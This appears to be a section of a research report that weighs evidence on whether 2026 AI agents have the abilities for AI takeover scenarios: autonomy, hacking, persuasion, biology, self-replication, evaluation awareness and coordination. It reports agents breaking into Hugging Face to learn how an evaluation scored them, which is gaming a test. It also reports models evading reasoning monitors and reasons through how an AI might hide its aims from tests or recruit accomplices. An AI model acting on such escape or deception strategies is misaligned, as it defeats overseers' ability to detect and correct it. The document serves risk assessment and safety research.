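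METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks in its earlier benchmark ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so there is very little data on where a model starts to fail if it completes most of the longest ones. Suppose only five tasks of about 12 hours determine the top of the curve, and b is 1. A model that completes three of them gets a horizon of 18 hours, and one that completes four gets 48 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

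METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses harder tasks than the old suite. Some would take people far longer, and others are more open-ended. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports from press coverage that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the working-week figure is rougher than the old measurements.

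A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some early progress look less impressive, but it doesn't explain away the recent gains, which came after models had passed that range.

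### Real work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, but a takeover would be messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a computer scored it.

The November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

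AI companies now publish figures on work their own employees assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with typical task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are very few for a fit, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrives at 16 minutes after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

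| What the figure measures | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours |
| METR's longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Not given |
| Employees' tasks at OpenAI, October 2026 | About 2.2 hours (fitted above) | About 16 minutes |
| Employees' tasks at Google | Not given | About 9 minutes |

Naam compares the company figures with estimates that extend METR's trend to newer models, and finds the estimates 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. If real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

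*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the lower figures. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

It isn't clear which figures are the better guide to a takeover. Employees who know their projects well finish quickly, which makes a task look short even if a newcomer would need all day. The contractors whose times METR used were newcomers, as an AI breaking into an unfamiliar network would be, so METR's figures may be the better guide for hacking. Running a secret business or managing accomplices seems more like the work at OpenAI or Epoch AI, though it leaves less room for error. If a plan has 50 steps that must each succeed the first time, an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps will complete the plan 61% of the time, and one that succeeds at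 95% will complete it only 8% of the time.

### Cyber operations

Hacking could help an AI escape its developers, steal money and computers, and interfere with anyone who tries to stop it. Researchers measure hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a whole attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to test whether models can carry out a 32-step cyberattack. In March 2026, it reported that, with a budget of ten million tokens each, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. A budget ten times as large improved results by up to 59%. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. If every step were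 equally hard and independent, finishing three times in ten would require a success rate of about 96% per step.

This is strong evidence that a model can chain many different skills without human help. It is weaker evidence about well-defended targets, because the range had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also has a seven-step range that simulates an industrial control system. The best models in the March results averaged fewer than two steps there, so they were much worse at attacking machinery than at attacking an office network.

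These results are old by the standards of the field, and OpenAI has since rated several models as Critical in cybersecurity. The newer models would probably do better on the range. But step 4 requires the AI both to break into a network and to keep its access while defenders disconnect machines, change passwords and restore backups.

### Persuasion

A persuasive AI can use people to make up for abilities it lacks. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI might need to persuade people to release it from confinement. In Karnofsky's, a population of AIs recruits human allies to rent buildings and sign contracts.

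In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that the AI changed what people did as well as what they said they believed.

Giving to charity is legal, though, and the donor can tell friends about it, while someone who agrees to hide a server for an AI risks prison. Anyone who refuses might also report the AI. Suppose each person an AI approaches has a 0.1% chance of joining and a 10% chance of reporting it. The AI's chance of finding a recruit before anyone reports it is 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 1%. If it becomes three times as persuasive and nothing else changes, its chance is only about 3%.

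An AI could improve these odds a great deal by choosing whom to approach, or by hiding what the work is for, since a technician who believes she works for an ordinary start-up would have no reason to report it. Studies of average persuasiveness measure neither skill. A long deception also requires the AI to keep its story consistent for months, so the evidence on long autonomous work is relevant here too.

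### Biology

In some scenarios, an AI uses a pathogen to kill or threaten people. It would need knowledge of biology, someone or something to do the laboratory work, and a way to survive the consequences.

The best test of practical help is a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus in the laboratory. About four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core of that work, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it.

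The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices complete the process, but it couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. The group with AI did better at four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate handicap) to 2.62 (a very large advantage).

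The models are also more than a year old. Anthropic has since concluded that Claude Mythos Preview likely crossed its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help for people with a basic technical background. No comparable trial has established how much 2026 models help with laboratory work.

A takeover might not depend on novices, because an AI with money could hire a competent technician. The trial provides little evidence about competent technicians, and the AI's own knowledge of biology would matter more if it hired one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* noted in September 2025 that nobody had credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons.

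### Sustaining and copying itself

A rebellious AI needs somewhere to run once its developers want to turn it off. It would have to obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find computers, pay for them and keep the copies working.

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests these abilities in 20 families of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

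Allowing ten attempts is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success corresponds to only about a 7% chance on each. An AI may be able to retry when it rents a server, since nobody cares about a failed booking, but probably not when it tries to steal its weights from a company that is watching.

Models have improved a lot since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so RepliBench gives only a lower bound on what today's best systems can do. OpenAI's figures give a more recent indication. In October, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs models for users. An escaped AI would need similar software, but running a few hundred copies on rented machines is much easier than serving OpenAI's huge number of customers at once.

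Cost could be a more lasting obstacle. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or close to $900,000 a year. List prices include a profit, so an AI running stolen weights would pay less. Even so, an organisation running as many agents as 1,000 such researchers might need hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and an income that large is hard to hide.

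### Strategic awareness

Step 3 requires an AI that understands what power would do for it, and to keep its plan secret, the AI must also know when people are watching. Nobody has a direct test for strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. The closest common measure is how well a model can tell an evaluation from real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

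Newer models seem to be better at this. According to OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (reported by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The card gives no rate to compare with the 2025 figures. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

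An AI that wants to hide its aims can be caught even if it recognises most tests. Suppose it mistakes a test for real use 1% of the time, and misbehaves whenever it does. It has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without revealing itself, but almost no chance of getting through 1,000. Developers who run many realistic tests therefore have a good chance of catching a model that recognises most tests but not all. The AI can avoid this by behaving well whenever it is in doubt, but it would then miss many real opportunities to misbehave.

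Evaluation awareness is also only indirect evidence about plans, because a model can recognize a test without planning to exploit that knowledge.

### Coordination among agents

Karnofsky's scenario requires a large number of AIs to act together against people. Until 2026, the evidence for this came mostly from games and small experiments. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

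METR's August report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Nobody had told them to work together in this way, so the incident is good evidence that current agents can organise on a large scale without a human manager.

This is weaker evidence about whether the agents would share an aim that conflicts with ours. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. They had the same kind of task and the same reason to seek that information, so they gave up very little by cooperating. Even so, about 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't take part. Agents that worked for different customers, or had to give up their own goals for the group, might cooperate much less.

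The timing supports both sides. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. A week is a long time if AIs can act in minutes. But Hugging Face had already noticed and disclosed the attack, and the agents didn't keep control of anything important. Agents that reveal themselves over something as minor as a test score also give their opponents time to prepare. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that the growth picked up significantly after the incident.

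### Power, chips and supply chains

AI relies on a great deal of human labour. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, engineers balance the power grid, and miners, sailors and lorry drivers supply fuel and materials. New chips come from factories that depend on thousands of specialised suppliers.

An AI can win at step 4 without running any of this itself if people keep going to work, just as a dictator can rule without knowing how to repair a power station. The AI has to run it all at step 5, permanence, if it has killed everyone or the survivors refuse to work.

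The AI would need some parts of the system sooner than others. Without people, a gas-fired power station would stop when its fuel supply failed, perhaps within days, whereas solar panels could keep working for years. Chips also last for years. If 10% of them failed annually and nobody replaced them, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. An AI that had secured some electricity could therefore survive for a long time before it needed a new chip factory, and might use that time to build one.

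There is least evidence on whether AI could keep an economy running without people. Some factories already run for days with nobody on the floor, but people still bring the materials, repair the machines and decide what to make. No published test measures whether AI can maintain even one power station through a year of breakdowns, let alone rebuild a supply chain. METR has extended its time-horizon method to self-driving cars, which are at least physical machines. It found similar exponential trends across the fields it examined, but very different absolute horizons. Driving on roads that people build and maintain is a small part of what an economy independent of people would require.

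The smallest economy that could sustain an AI might be much simpler than ours, since it wouldn't have to feed or house people. It could also use older, less efficient chips that are easier to make. Nobody knows how small it could be. A writer who claims that AI could soon kill everyone and keep running without us has to assume either very rapid progress in robotics or a long period in which people help build the robots. Karnofsky assumes the second, which is more plausible because companies already have commercial reasons to automate factories and warehouses.

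### Are the agents of 2026 APS systems?

There is a respectable case that systems with Carlsmith's three properties, advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, already exist.

Hacking and persuasion are on Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power. AI has now beaten experts at one form of persuasion, and OpenAI rates its best models as able to attack well-defended systems without human help. Agents that finish a week's work on METR's tasks must be planning, or doing something similar enough that the difference doesn't matter for predicting their behaviour. Carlsmith doesn't require them to plan all the time or to have long-term goals. As for strategic awareness, the models are trained on a great deal of text about power, can explain what more computers or a shutdown would mean for them, and can often tell when people are testing them. The agents that broke into Hugging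 Face used access to other computers as a means to an end, which is the kind of behaviour the concept describes.

The claim that today's models outperform the best humans at whole professions looks weak, partly because doing a task well is different from doing a job. Carlsmith has in mind whole activities such as military strategy, which a collection of systems would have to automate almost fully. A model can raise more money than a canvasser without automating politics, and finding software flaws is only one part of a cyber campaign, in which somebody also has to choose targets and respond to the other side. Epoch AI also couldn't find a model that met its standard for an ordinary employee.

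The evidence that current systems can plan is less clear than their long time horizons suggest. At 80% reliability, agents at OpenAI manage about 16 minutes of real work. They make plans but often fail to carry them out. The evidence for strategic awareness mostly concerns what models know. The Hugging Face agents show that some of this knowledge affects how models act, but METR traced the agents' behaviour to pursuing a test score rather than power more generally.

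The best agents of 2026 probably meet all three conditions weakly on a loose reading of the definition. On a strict reading, they clearly meet the planning condition in part, perhaps meet the awareness condition, and fail the first condition. The loose reading is closer to Carlsmith's text because he deliberately chose a low threshold.

Accepting the loose reading changes the risk estimate less than one might expect. Carlsmith's overall figure of about 5% in 2021 came from multiplying his 65% for the first premise by his probabilities for the other five, whose product is about 7.7%. If APS systems already exist, the 65% becomes 100%, but the total doesn't simply rise to 7.7%, because he estimated the later premises with future systems in mind, many of them far stronger than today's. Anyone who counts GPT-6 Astra as an APS system also has to lower the chance that a typical APS system could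 disempower humanity, unless better ones follow soon. His argument then depends on how quickly agents will improve, and the 3.6-month doubling time and Naam's figures imply very different rates.

### Which scenarios need which abilities

The table compares four scenarios from earlier sections. "Required" means the scenario fails without the ability. "Helpful" means the ability makes success more likely, but something else could take its place. "Replaceable" means somebody has to do the work, but people could do it for the AI. A dash means the ability plays little part. The marks are judgements about the usual form of each scenario, and several could change in a different version.

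| Ability | One superior AI takes over in secret | A large population of AIs rebels | A weaker AI rebels and loses, but kills millions | People gradually hand over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | Required | Required | Helpful | Required |
| Cyber operations | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | – |
| Persuasion | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Biology | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | – |
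| Sustaining and copying itself | Required | Required | Helpful | Replaceable |
| Strategic awareness | Required | Required | Required | Helpful |
| Coordination among agents | Helpful | Required | Helpful | Replaceable |
| Running power, chips and supply chains | Replaceable, unless people die | Replaceable, unless people die | – | Required |

The table never marks hacking, persuasion or biology as required, because an AI that is poor at one of them can try another. These abilities also have the most impressive or worrying test results. The two takeover scenarios depend more on long autonomous work and on an AI's ability to sustain itself, where the evidence is mixed or old.

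The third column has the fewest requirements. An AI that only has to do terrible damage before it loses can succeed with a short plan, a few copies of itself and one sufficiently dangerous weapon. In the last column, the AI needs no secrecy or weapons, but it has to do nearly all the work people do now, including physical work.

"Replaceable" is also the least certain mark in the two takeover columns. It depends on the assumption that millions of people would keep working for an AI that had openly seized power, because it paid or threatened them or because they didn't know who was giving the orders. Human conquerors have often managed this, but they had soldiers to enforce it, while an AI without its own army would have to persuade some people to guard the rest.
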